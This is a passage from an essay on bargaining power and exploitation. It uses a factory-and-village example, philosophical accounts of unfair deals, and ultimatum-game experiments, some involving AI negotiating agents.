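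Krier suggests that a health insurer's agent could look at a person's eating habits and offer her a lower premium if her own agent steers her away from sugar. This might prevent some illness, which the example doesn't mention. But once most careful eaters have accepted the offer, the insurer has reason to suspect the people who refused, and their premiums rise. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute site, where the essay appeared, asked readers to consider the scheme from the other side, with the insurer holding their diet and exercise data. For risks that people can't change, such as an inherited disease, the scheme would do the harm Hirshleifer described and bring little of Krier's benefit.

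### When everyone knows what everyone earns

Pay secrecy is also a friction, and removing it can lower workers' wages. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, studied US state laws that protect private-sector workers' right to tell each other what they earn. They followed wages before and after the laws took effect and found that the laws lowered wages by about 2%.

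Their explanation is that transparency makes it easier for an employer to refuse a raise. Suppose ten workers each produce 80 and earn 50, and one threatens to quit unless she gets 60. If pay is secret, the employer agrees, because a profit of 20 on her work is better than none. If pay is public and her nine colleagues would all demand the same, the raise would cost 100 in total, while losing her would cost only the 30 in profit she brings in now. The employer would rather let her leave, and she knows it, so her threat no longer works.

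*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019) studies online markets for low-skill temporary jobs. Under transparency, wages were lower but more equal. Employers hired more people, and in a field experiment their profits rose by 27%. The lower wages alone don't show that workers were worse off overall, because the extra hiring benefited people who would otherwise have had no job.

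Workers as a group lost, but those who had earned less than their colleagues may have gained relative to them. Marginal Revolution's *Do pay transparency laws raise wages?* (2023) quotes an estimate that Canadian salary disclosure laws narrowed the gender pay gap among university professors by 20–30%. A Danish law narrowed the gap by 13%, but only because it held down men's wages. So secrecy had been protecting workers who could credibly threaten to leave, not the weakest ones. An earlier version of the US study, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021), adds that transparency has little effect on average wages when workers don't bargain individually, as under a union contract or where employers post fixed wages.

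Uniform terms thus protect people who would do badly in individual talks because they haggle poorly or have no good alternative. Part of this protection comes from giving worse terms to people with strong outside options. The group does better on average if uniformity makes the other side afraid to lose people, as it did with the download, and worse if it makes the other side less willing to give in, as it did with wages. If an employer's agent could prove to every applicant's agent what it pays everyone else, applicants would find it very hard to negotiate higher pay.

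### Evasion, delay and the price of a threat

Some people have little leverage except that watching or chasing them is expensive. The political scientist James Scott described this in a Malaysian rice-farming village in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers worked slowly, pretended not to understand and pilfered, but seldom confronted the landowners openly. The landowners could not supervise everyone. Delegates that monitor every contract at no cost would remove much of this leverage.

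Delay protects whoever prefers things as they are. Each month of legal procedure gives a tenant facing eviction another month of housing. Slow talks cost the factory money if it needs the village's consent to open, but if it is already running, the villagers' health suffers while the talks go on.

High bargaining costs also make it unprofitable to threaten large numbers of people. Suppose a clean factory has 60, the village has 40, and no deal could make both better off. If bargaining is free and the factory can commit to the dirty-fuel threat described earlier, the village will again pay 4 to avoid it, leaving the factory with 64 and the village with 36. But if collecting money from every household costs the factory 5, the threat isn't worth making and the village keeps its 40.

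Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle use the term "desirable inefficiency" for cases where designers make a system less efficient on purpose. One of their examples is a stock exchange that sends orders through miles of coiled cable, which delays them by a tiny fraction of a second. The delay keeps the fastest traders from exploiting everyone else. Something similar might suit markets in which some delegates are much faster than others.

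Effort can also carry information. Shahidi and colleagues warn that if agents write tailored job applications for almost nothing, employers will be flooded with them and find it harder to choose well. They expect platforms to respond by charging fees, perhaps for each post. Applicants would then spend money instead of time. Writing a letter takes an evening whether the applicant is rich or poor, but a fee that deters a poor applicant may be trivial to a rich one.

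### Friction that protects the strong

Most of the expense and effort that poor people face in ordinary life does not protect them. Suppose smoke from a factory does 50 worth of damage to each of 10,000 households, and a lawsuit costs 2,000. No household will sue alone, although the total damage is 500,000. The factory has that full amount at stake, so it can easily afford a lawyer. Benefit forms work similarly. They are hardest for people who are ill, busy or unable to read them well, and the agency saves money when someone gives up. A delegate that files the claim correctly in a few seconds clearly benefits its principal.

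AI agents could also help buyers in ordinary purchases. Some firms profit when customers choose the wrong phone contract for how they use their phones, and Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to end much of that profit. They also point out that a family may buy a home once a decade from someone who sells homes every day, and that an agent with experience from millions of sales could close this gap.

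Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues, argues that large platforms could preserve the friction that benefits them by restricting how outside agents communicate with theirs. Leaving would then be as hard for customers as before, and the platforms would keep their market power even though the technology could make switching easy. If they succeed, he expects them to continue to capture a disproportionate share of the gains.

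The grocery law in New Jersey combines both approaches. It keeps sellers from using personal data, and it makes suing them easier, since it is the first such state law that lets shoppers bring their own cases, including class actions. Each cost has to be judged by whom it stops:

| Friction | Whom it mainly protects | When removing it helps the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers don't know what each buyer would pay | Buyers with urgent needs and no other seller | Sellers compete, or learn just enough to offer discounts to people who otherwise couldn't buy |
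| Insurers don't know who will fall ill | People at high risk | People can use the information to stay well, or already have long-term cover |
| Workers don't know each other's pay | Workers who can threaten to leave | The weaker workers are underpaid compared with colleagues, or workers bargain together |
| Making demands of many people is expensive | People whom someone could profitably threaten | The law already forbids the threat and courts enforce it |
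| Suing, claiming benefits and comparing offers take time and money | Firms and agencies that would otherwise pay out | Nearly always, if courts and agencies can handle the extra claims |
| Scattered people can't easily organise | Whoever faces them across the table | Members can bind themselves before the other side approaches them one by one |

### Ten thousand agents at once

The difficulty of organising matters most for the argument about power. Krier imagines a factory proposing to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition "in a nanosecond" and naming one price for all of them. He reports no trial of such a coalition, so the case for it depends on assumptions about how the residents and the factory would behave.

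The factory and village example already treats the village as a single bargainer, so even a perfect coalition would get the residents only the 25 they receive under Nash's theory, while the factory gets 75. Pooling also doesn't remove the need that leads people to accept low prices. Krier accepts that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now, and 10,000 households in his position would accept a low price even if they bargained together.

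Faster bargaining does not solve the problem of holdouts. Suppose the factory has the right to emit smoke that costs each household 100, and it would install filters if the households paid it 600,000, or 60 each. Every household would gain from paying its share. But each would gain more if the others paid for the filters, so a delegate loyal to one household has a reason to claim that the household barely notices the smoke. If enough delegates do this, the coalition can't raise the money.

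If the residents hold the right instead, each can demand too much for giving it up. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least it would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same price, which is meant to keep members from gaining by overstating their minimum. This nearly works in a large group where no single entry sets the price, but it fails if everyone must consent. Suppose three households would accept 10, 20 and 60, and a factory would pay up to 300 in total. The common price has to be 60 to satisfy the third household. If that household claims 90 instead, the factory pays 270 and the household gets 30 more. The club could let a majority decide, but then some families would have to breathe smoke they never agreed to.

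He also suggests that people who name very high prices should pay a periodic fee based on the price they claim. That would discourage bluffing, but it would burden the parents of the child with asthma most, because their high price is sincere and they may not have the money for the fee. Another of his safeguards requires a coalition that vetoes a project to reimburse the people who would have benefited, so a village with a right to clean air would have to pay to exercise that right.

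A factory that needs only a majority can also split the coalition with side deals. It offers 10 to each of the first 5,001 households that sign, although the smoke would do 100 in damage to each household. A single household almost never decides the result, and if the smoke is coming anyway, 10 is better than nothing, so a loyal delegate signs as fast as it can. The factory pays about 50,000 and causes 1,000,000 in damage. Fast bargaining helps the factory here, since its agent can send all the offers at once. To prevent this, the residents' delegates would have to commit to the group before any offer arrives, for instance with a contract that binds each household once 9,000 others have joined. Software could make such contracts easy, which seems to be the strongest part of Krier's idea, but they would help only residents who set them up in time.

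The other side can organise too. Five firms could always meet in one room, so easier coordination strengthens them less than it strengthens 10,000 strangers, which supports Krier's case. The law also limits what firms may do together. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of shared pricing algorithms in conspiracies to restrain trade, according to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. But no such ban stops the people who would gain from the factory, such as its suppliers and future employees, from forming their own coalition, and Krier wants agents to help them bargain directly with the holdouts.

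The factory can also ask every other valley for a price on the same afternoon. In the earlier case where each side gets its alternative only by leaving, the factory could earn 60 elsewhere and the village kept 40. If a quick search finds a poorer valley where the factory could earn 70, the village keeps 30, however well its residents have organised. The coalition could prevent this only by including the other valleys, whose residents may need the factory more.

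## Whether a deal that benefits everyone can still be unfair

A hiker is lost in the desert and will die without water. A stranger with a spare bottle offers it to her for $1,000, and she pays. The bottle is worth almost nothing to him and saves her life, so both gain, just as the village does when it signs a deal for 25 because it would get 10 without one. Most people still think the stranger treated her badly. In a harsher version by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, the rescuer charges her everything she owns.

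The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses the hiker to illustrate *mutually advantageous exploitation*, a consensual deal that benefits both sides but takes unfair advantage of one. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the debate, pointed out that the victim of such a deal is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one. Using this definition requires knowing what a fair deal would have been, which philosophers have found hard to say.

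### What the water should cost

One possible standard of fairness is that both sides gain equally. Suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million. If she pays $1,000 for the bottle, she gains $999,000 and the stranger gains about $1,000, so she gets 99.9% of the surplus. If exploiting someone meant taking most of the surplus, she would be exploiting him. Splitting the gains equally, as Nash's theory did when it gave the factory 75 and the village 25, would put the price of the bottle at about $500,000.

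Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue instead that people who profit from others in need treat them unfairly unless they make sure those needs are met. This explains the worry about sweatshops, but it doesn't work as a general test. One rich person can buy another's yacht for an unfairly low price, and two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can afford to meet the other's needs.

For Wertheimer, the fair price is what the water would fetch in a competitive market where nobody takes advantage of the other side's ignorance or special vulnerability. John Locke argued similarly in 1661 that a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because that was the going price there, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100. By this standard, the stranger in the desert acts unfairly, and so does a retailer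 who charges a rushed parent extra for infant formula.

It is less useful in the village's case, because there is no market in valleys to set a price. We could imagine one, but the price would depend on the market we imagined. The village would get close to 40 if many factories competed for one valley, but little more than 10 if many valleys competed for one factory.

### The nonworseness claim

Wertheimer also imagined how someone accused of exploitation might defend himself:

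1. I have a right not to deal with you at all.
2. You agree to this deal, and it leaves you better off than no deal.
3. So making the deal can't be morally worse than leaving you alone.
4. Leaving you alone would not be wrong, so the deal can't be seriously wrong either.

The third step is the *nonworseness claim*, which usually includes the condition that the deal must not harm outsiders. Wertheimer rejected the claim, and most philosophers who write about exploitation are sceptical of it, but it has some force. After a hurricane, one man drives into the disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices while his neighbour stays at home. People condemn the seller but seldom blame the neighbour, even though he helped nobody.

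The hiker is a poor test of the argument because most people think the stranger has a duty to save her, so the first step fails. The argument is stronger where no such duty exists. Suppose a company can either open a factory in a poor country and pay very low wages, or not open one there at all. If workers there eagerly take the jobs, it is hard to see why opening the factory would be worse than not opening it.

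Benjamin Ferguson, in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, showed that common beliefs about unfair deals conflict. Many people believe that unfair deals are impermissible, that a mutually beneficial deal is better than no deal, and that permissible acts are better than impermissible ones. Together these imply that refusing an unfair but mutually beneficial deal is also impermissible. If refusing were permissible, it would be better than the deal, which contradicts the second belief. Yet few people believe that a company must trade with everyone it could help.

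In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) accepts part of this unwelcome conclusion. He imagines that Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. A sweatshop owner offers him the money for 100 days of work, 16 hours a day with no breaks, and Bob would gladly accept. Horton argues that it would be wrong for the owner to make this offer, and also wrong to keep the money. Bob's labour is worth far more than $1,000 to the owner, who could give him much easier work and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong to let someone suffer a significant harm when sparing them would leave nobody worse off.

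This is very demanding when applied to the factory. If living on 10 counts as a significant harm, the factory would have to offer terms that leave the village with 40, because the factory would still have the 60 it gets without a deal. It would be wrong for the factory to insist on 75 or to walk away. The village would be entitled to the most that a perfect negotiator could have won for it.

Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, objects that an exploiter can't always break even. His example is foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, who may work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they quit and don't find a new employer within two weeks. The government can hardly work out which immigration policy would leave it exactly as well off as it would be without these workers, but the arrangement still looks exploitative.

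Muñoz instead denies that permissible acts are always better than impermissible ones. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can hold open a small gap and save one child, or a larger gap and save both. Either would crush both of the passer-by's arms. He may refuse to help, because nobody has to give up their arms. But if he is willing to give them up, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though saving one is no worse than saving none. The loss of his arms excuses doing nothing, but it does not excuse saving one child when he could save both. Muñoz argues that, in the same way, a right not to transact does not include a right to exploit.

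This defeats the fourth step of the exploiter's defence, since a deal can be wrong even if it is no worse than a permissible refusal. It doesn't explain why exploitation is wrong, as Muñoz admits. Giving Bob the money would cost the owner the profit from Bob's labour, and if people may protect their arms, it is unclear why they may not protect their profits.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies more directly that fairness itself matters. Someone who infers that a deal can't be wrong because both sides gain and consent has assumed that nothing else counts. The same kind of reasoning would justify forcing people into deals that benefit them, because it could ignore consent just as the original argument ignores fairness. This reply seems right, but it makes the objection depend on fairness, so critics of the deal still need to say which terms would be fair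 and why.

### Better off than what?

Much of that disagreement is about the starting point from which gains are measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who needs money at once because someone has burgled her hotel room, leaving her only a phone to sell. Given time, she might get $1,000 for it. The one buyer she can find would pay up to $200, and she is desperate enough to accept $100. A price of $150 would split the gains equally. The buyer had nothing to do with the burglary, but he gets the phone cheaply because of it, and the calculation does not take that into account.

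Suppose the factory and the village agree on 75 for the factory and 25 for the village. We can compare this deal with what each side would get without one, using at least three starting points. The first is the status quo, which gives the factory 60 and the village 10. The second is the world without some past wrong. Say the company illegally drained the village's fishing lake years ago, and that without this wrong the two sides would get 50 and 20. The third is a just distribution, which depends on one's theory of justice. Say the village has a right to clean air, so the factory must run at reduced output and the two sides get 30 and 40. A full agreement is worth a total of 100 in each case.

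| Starting point | Factory and village without a deal | What the 75/25 deal changes for the factory | What it changes for the village | Split with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 60 and 10 | +15 | +15 | 75 and 25 |
| No past wrong | 50 and 20 | +25 | +5 | 65 and 35 |
| Just distribution (right to clean air) | 30 and 40 | +45 | −15 | 45 and 55 |

The claim that everyone gains from a deal is incomplete unless it specifies a baseline. This deal is a Pareto improvement over the status quo, but it leaves the village 15 worse off than the just distribution would.

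The row for the lake is less obvious, because the village gains 5 even from its weakened position, so the deal is still a Pareto improvement. But if the company had left the lake alone, the village would have bargained from a stronger position and, if both sides gained equally, would have received 35. On Hillel Steiner's account, exploitation occurs when one side gains more from a deal, and the other gains less, than they would have without an earlier injustice.

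Zwolinski gives two cases against judging a deal's fairness by the history behind it. If a hiker gets stranded through her own bad planning, no one has wronged her, but he thinks it would still be exploitation to demand everything she owns for rescuing her. And a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson profits from a crime without exploiting anyone. So the company's terms could be unfair even if it had done nothing wrong in the past, and the drained lake alone doesn't prove that they are.

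The economist John Roemer proposed testing whether a group would do better, and everyone else worse, if the group withdrew from society with its proper share of the assets. That share depends on the theory of justice being applied. It might be what the group's members own now, an equal share of all property, or something else. (Roemer also required that the others dominate the group, a notion he admitted was unclear.) The test helps people see where they disagree. Two people who both accept it will still reach opposite verdicts on the factory if only one thinks the village's proper share includes the air.

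### The pianist and the trumpeter

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite hoped that game theory could settle such disputes. In a lecture at Cambridge in December 1954, published the next year as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, he described Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, who are neighbours with thin walls and are free to practise at the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. If they can't agree, they may both play at once, which Matthew prefers to silence but Luke does not.

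Braithwaite calculated that out of every 43 evenings, Matthew should play on 26 and Luke on 17. Matthew gets more because he can put up with the noise more easily. The factory's threat to burn dirty fuel worked for the same reason. But Braithwaite offered his numbers as advice on sharing the evenings fairly, and John Rawls thought this was a mistake.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He pushed Braithwaite's example further by giving Matthew a drum kit and making him indifferent to whether Luke plays. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would then be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked. Rawls concluded that the method needed a morally acceptable starting point, which bargaining theory can't supply. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later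 book in which Rawls extends the point to whole societies, saying that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably build up over time. He proposed asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, strong or weak, so that nobody could press an advantage.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen objects that predicting a bargain is different from judging it. Workers in a town with high unemployment may accept terrible wages because they would starve otherwise. A formula might correctly predict the wage, and might even divide the gains symmetrically between them and their employer, but the workers could still be exploited because their bargaining power was so poor. Sen's point doesn't require any particular theory of justice. If the village settles for 25, we can infer something about its alternatives,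 but not yet what it deserves.

The village could ask for a neutral arbitrator, but Brian Barry argued that each side will reject an arbitrator if it expects to do better by bargaining directly, so any arbitrator acceptable to both would have to come close to Nash's solution. This is a good reason to expect power to shape the terms, and it fits Tomasik's view that compromises have to reflect power. It also explains why the factory would refuse to bargain from Rawls's starting point, but a party's refusal to accept a standard is weak evidence against it.

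### Gauthier's attempt to save bargaining

David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining, but agreed that the starting point had to be made fair first. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he rejected two candidates. James Buchanan would start from whatever people end up with when they don't cooperate, including anything they have taken from each other by force. John Harsanyi would start from the threat point. Gauthier thought both let people bargain with what they had gained by coercion. He wrote that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*).

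He therefore added a condition, the *proviso*, that nobody may improve his own situation by worsening someone else's. He adapted it from Robert Nozick's reading of Locke, who had said that people taking land for themselves should leave "enough, and as good" for others. The bargainers start from what each would have if everyone had obeyed the proviso, and can then bargain as selfishly as they like.

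The proviso clearly rules out the factory's threat to burn dirty fuel, because the factory would gain from that fuel only by frightening the village. Without the threat, the split goes from 79 and 21 back to 75 and 25. The ordinary smoke is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how we read the word "by" in the proviso. The factory would emit the same smoke if the valley were empty, so one could say that it profits from cheap production and merely happens to harm the village. One could also say that production is cheap only because the village bears part of the cost. If the proviso allows the smoke, the village gets 25. If it forbids the smoke and the no-deal payoffs become 30 and 40, the village gets 55.

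Gauthier also had to explain why a strong party would accept the proviso. He argues that cooperation based on coercion tends to be unstable. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both groups would gain, since the masters would no longer have to pay for guards and the slaves would no longer be beaten. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only to escape coercion that has ended.

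The argument from stability works only if the masters can't bring the guards back. Gauthier recognised that coercive arrangements can last when ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology supports them. He replied that such supports undermine the equal rationality of persons on which an impartial morality depends. That reply won't persuade a master who has better weapons and no interest in an impartial morality. The argument therefore protects the weaker side least when the gap in power is widest.

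Lehning raises a different problem. In Gauthier's theory, rights against coercion are the basis for the bargaining and not something the parties agree on, so the bargain doesn't justify those rights. Most of the moral questions are settled before anyone makes an offer, and a reader who doubts the rights will doubt the outcome.

Egalitarians complain that the proviso removes too little. If the village is poor because its soil is bad, nobody has worsened its situation, so it starts bargaining at 10. People who have nothing to offer are worse off still. Gauthier accepted that some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, and many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the whole approach. Still, his proviso is better than accepting the threat point, since it stops the factory from being paid for threatening to poison people.

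### What consent changes

The argument for letting the village sign does not depend on showing that 25 is fair. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, assumes that a deal is unfair and argues that valid consent makes it permissible anyway. He once considered selling his used smartwatch, worth about $75, to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. He asks why, if he may sell the watch for $75 or give it away, his consent should count for nothing at a price in between. He thinks the same holds for people's labour.

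One might answer that someone who gives a watch away wants to benefit the other person, while a poor worker accepts low pay because she can't get more. Ferguson replies that buyers often can't tell these motives apart. If the difference mattered, whether a buyer wronged the seller would depend on thoughts the buyer couldn't know. This reply is reasonable for neighbours selling watches, but less convincing when an employer knows that his workers have no alternative.

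Much then depends on what makes consent valid. Ferguson considers three things that can invalidate it: fraud, pressure that stops people from thinking clearly, and coercion. A competent delegate would help with the first two, since it could check the other side's claims and would not panic at a deadline. Ferguson defines coercion as getting someone to agree by threatening to do something one has no right to do. The stranger in the desert has a duty to rescue the hiker, so he coerces her when he threatens to leave her there, and her consent is invalid. By contrast, a well-paid academic who takes a badly paid second job to fund her photography consents validly, because her employer had no duty to offer her anything.

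Whether the village's consent is valid depends on whether the factory has a right to emit smoke. If it does, the factory is only declining to give something up without payment. If it doesn't, "sign or we carry on" is a threat to do wrong, and the village's signature doesn't excuse the terms. A better delegate can't fix this. Nor can the village's consent settle who had a right to what, because we have to know that before we can say whether the consent was valid.

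Ferguson admits that explaining the wrong as coercion gives an awkward result in some rescues. Suppose a man finds a woman who will die in a pit unless he helps her out. Leaving her there seems worse than charging her an outrageous price. So a man who makes the coercive offer behaves better than one who walks on, even though the offer is wrong because it threatens to leave her there.

### Forbidding the deal

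A ban on unfair terms can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that it may risk "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". If the law forbids the village to sign for 25 and the factory won't offer more, the village goes back to 10. The ban does nothing about the poverty that made the bad terms possible.

Sometimes a limit on the terms improves them. Suppose the law requires that the village receive at least 35. The factory would keep 65, still more than the 60 it would get without the deal, so it signs and the village gains another 10. With a minimum of 45, the factory would keep only 55 and would refuse. A minimum helps as long as it stays below 40, but a legislator who doesn't know the factory's real alternatives could easily misjudge that threshold. In a competitive market, the stronger party may have no room to offer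 more, and then any minimum above the going price would end some deals. Wood also suggested giving vulnerable people resources directly, so that they can afford to refuse.

Faraci defends the view that an employer can wrong a worker by underpaying him even when outsiders should do nothing that would make the employer withdraw the job. He calls this the "Reasonable View" and complains that both sides of the sweatshop debate have neglected it. The employer could pay more, so we can ask whether he should. But an outsider may only be able to influence whether the worker has the bad job or no job, and the bad job can be better.

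A deal can therefore be unfair even if it would be wrong to forbid it. A post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?*, argues that an exploiter can't dismiss a claim for redress by pointing out that the victim benefited and consented. The argument is also relevant to treaties that weaker parties signed under pressure. If the post is right, the village can sign for 25 because it needs the money now, and the company may still owe it something for the lake.

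## Experiments on how people enforce fairness when they delegate

The factory may ignore moral arguments, but the village can always refuse to sign. If the village cares only about money, it has no reason to refuse an offer of 11, which is more than the 10 it has now. Real people often refuse such offers, and experimenters have studied this since 1982 with the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, offers to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

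If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, and proposers would offer as little as possible. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% in a group in the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in a small Japanese group. Most responders reject offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

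These rejections give even a selfish proposer a reason to be generous. Suppose the sum is 100, nine responders in ten would accept 40, and four in ten would accept 20. Offering 40 earns the proposer 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average, while offering 20 earns only 0.4 × 80 = 32. Fear of rejection explains only part of proposers' generosity. A meta-analysis by Engel (2011) found that people still give away about 28% on average in the *dictator game*, where the other player has to take whatever she is given.

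Now suppose the factory makes the village one final offer. If both behaved like the average players in these experiments, the village would get 40% of the surplus of 30 and finish with 22. An offer that left the village with 11 would be risky for the factory, because the village would lose 1 by refusing and the factory would lose 29. Unlike the factory's threat to burn dirty fuel, the village's threat to refuse is believable if the villagers are angry enough to give up 1.

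A delegate that only maximises the village's money would accept 11. If the factory's delegate knows this, it will offer 11, and the village will get half of what the villagers might have won by refusing low offers out of anger. The village's delegate isn't fully loyal if the villagers would rather keep their 10 than accept an insulting offer. But it can act on this preference only if someone tells it.

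### When a refusal costs the stronger side little

Nicholas and Rai, in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?*, tested what happens when a responder's refusal hurts the proposer less. Of the 230 students they recruited at Monash University in Australia, 120 played a modified ultimatum game over 30 Australian dollars. If the responder refused, she got nothing, but the proposer still received a fixed amount, which was 0, 12, 18, 23, 27 or 30 dollars. Proposers stated an offer for each amount, and responders stated the least they would accept.

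When a refusal would cost them nothing, 33 of the 60 proposers offered nothing. Yet when the fixed amount was 0 or 12, the same 33 people offered about as much as the other 27, which is good evidence that the risk of refusal makes selfish people offer more. Once the fixed amount reached 23, they offered clearly less than the others.

Responders lowered their demands too, but more slowly than proposers lowered their offers, so deals broke down more often as the proposer's position improved. Even when a refusal could not hurt the proposer at all, 35 of the 60 responders demanded something.

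Nicholas and Rai tested whether a difference in bargaining power can be efficient and still unfair. They inferred fairness from the students' offers and demands instead of asking them what was fair. A difference counted as unfair if responders on average demanded more than proposers offered and selfish proposers offered less than other proposers. By this test, the game was fair up to a fixed amount of 18 and unfair from 23. Their measure of efficiency changed at the same point, so they found no robust evidence that an efficient difference was unfair. The same pattern appeared among the other 110 students, who played a version in which the responder could take 10 dollars instead of bargaining.

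The result depends heavily on how Nicholas and Rai defined efficiency. They gave less weight to money that the proposer took without the responder's consent, and under some conditions counted it as bad. This report uses the ordinary definition, which simply adds up the money. By that definition, the most unequal version is the most efficient, because its players always receive the full 30 between them. That version is also unfair by Nicholas and Rai's own test, so under the ordinary definition their data contain a clear case of people resisting an efficient difference in power as unfair.

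The factory's 60 out of 100 is the same proportion as 18 out of 30, the borderline case. Some of the alternative tests classified 18 out of 30 as unfair.

The reason for the weakness may also matter. Nicholas and Rai describe earlier experiments in which several responders competed to deal with one proposer. As the number of competitors rose, responders demanded less, their demands stayed below what proposers offered, and more deals went through. This is a bad sign for the village if the factory can invite bids from other valleys, because people seem much less willing to punish a low offer when someone else would take it.

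### Hiring someone to be selfish

Delegation can also change how the stronger side behaves. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Recipients could not reject what they were given, so the experiments tested the generosity of principals and their agents rather than their fear of refusal.

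In the experiments in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), a participant could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one, or leave the choice to another person. Other participants could then pay to punish people. Delegating shifted responsibility away from the person who delegated, which gave people a strong motive to do it.

Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, found that delegating a decision can shift blame even when the intermediary can choose only between two unfair divisions. People who acted selfishly through such an intermediary were punished less and earned more than those who did so directly. A software delegate that follows its owner's orders resembles this powerless intermediary, but the intermediaries in the experiment were people, and punishing a program may feel pointless.

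Using an intermediary can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had one participant divide money and either that person or a spokesperson announce the division. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division than if the decision maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the message. So a factory that sends an agent to make a harsh offer can't count on escaping blame, especially if the agent words the offer badly.

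### Bargaining against a machine

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested how people bargain with an AI. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds of bargaining over 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's share to 60% of its value and the second player's to 40%, so the first player had the stronger bargaining position.

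Theory predicts a very unequal deal. In the final stage the first player could demand all 100 points, but after two delays they would be worth 36 to him. He would therefore accept 60 at the second stage, which one delay also reduces to 36. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 to her after the delay. A second player who cared only about points should thus accept 16 at the start, but almost nobody offered that little.

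One group of 26 bargained with each other, and the other two groups bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Nobody received the model's points in the second group, but in the third they could count toward another participant's pay.

| | Against a person | Against AI, points go to nobody | Against AI, points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average first offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
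| Equal divisions among 130 first offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of first offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered less to the AI than to a person, even when another person might receive the AI's points. When the AI made the offers, however, people were much less likely to refuse if a person might benefit. Both effects favour the stronger side. A strong principal whose agent makes the first offer gets fewer refusals because people don't want to hurt the person it represents. That sympathy doesn't extend to a weak principal whose agent receives the first offer, and she is offered about 3 points less than if she had bargained in person.

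The evidence on refusals is limited. People refused 18 of 129 low offers in the second group and 3 of 126 in the third, but each group had only 26 people, who made several decisions each, so a few stubborn participants could account for much of the difference. Fu and colleagues also told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants had to infer that the AI's points might go to someone else. However, this pay rule halved the chance that a refusal would affect the participant's own pay. That should have made refusing more attractive, which makes the drop in refusals more striking.

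GPT-5.4 refused about 18% of the offers below 50, so it did not behave like a delegate that accepts any positive amount. It then asked for about 42 on average in its counteroffers, which was worth 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, the amount it asked for was worth less after the delay than the offer it had refused. When it made the first offer, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, close to the average in human experiments. The prompt gave it the rules, its role and the history of the round. A model with strict orders to maximise its principal's earnings might act differently, so these figures don't show that every AI delegate would protect the village from an offer of 11.

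Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review had mixed results. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) also found that people offer less when a language model decides whether to accept. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people reject disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person, but the Osaka experiment found no difference. Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who bargained with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled bargaining between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers.

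In the imagined consumer negotiations used by Shen and Jin (2024), people adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among participants from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, which makes this perhaps the most worrying result for poorer people. If it holds in real purchases, a seller could gain just by telling customers that an algorithm set the price.

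### Instructions, rules and goals

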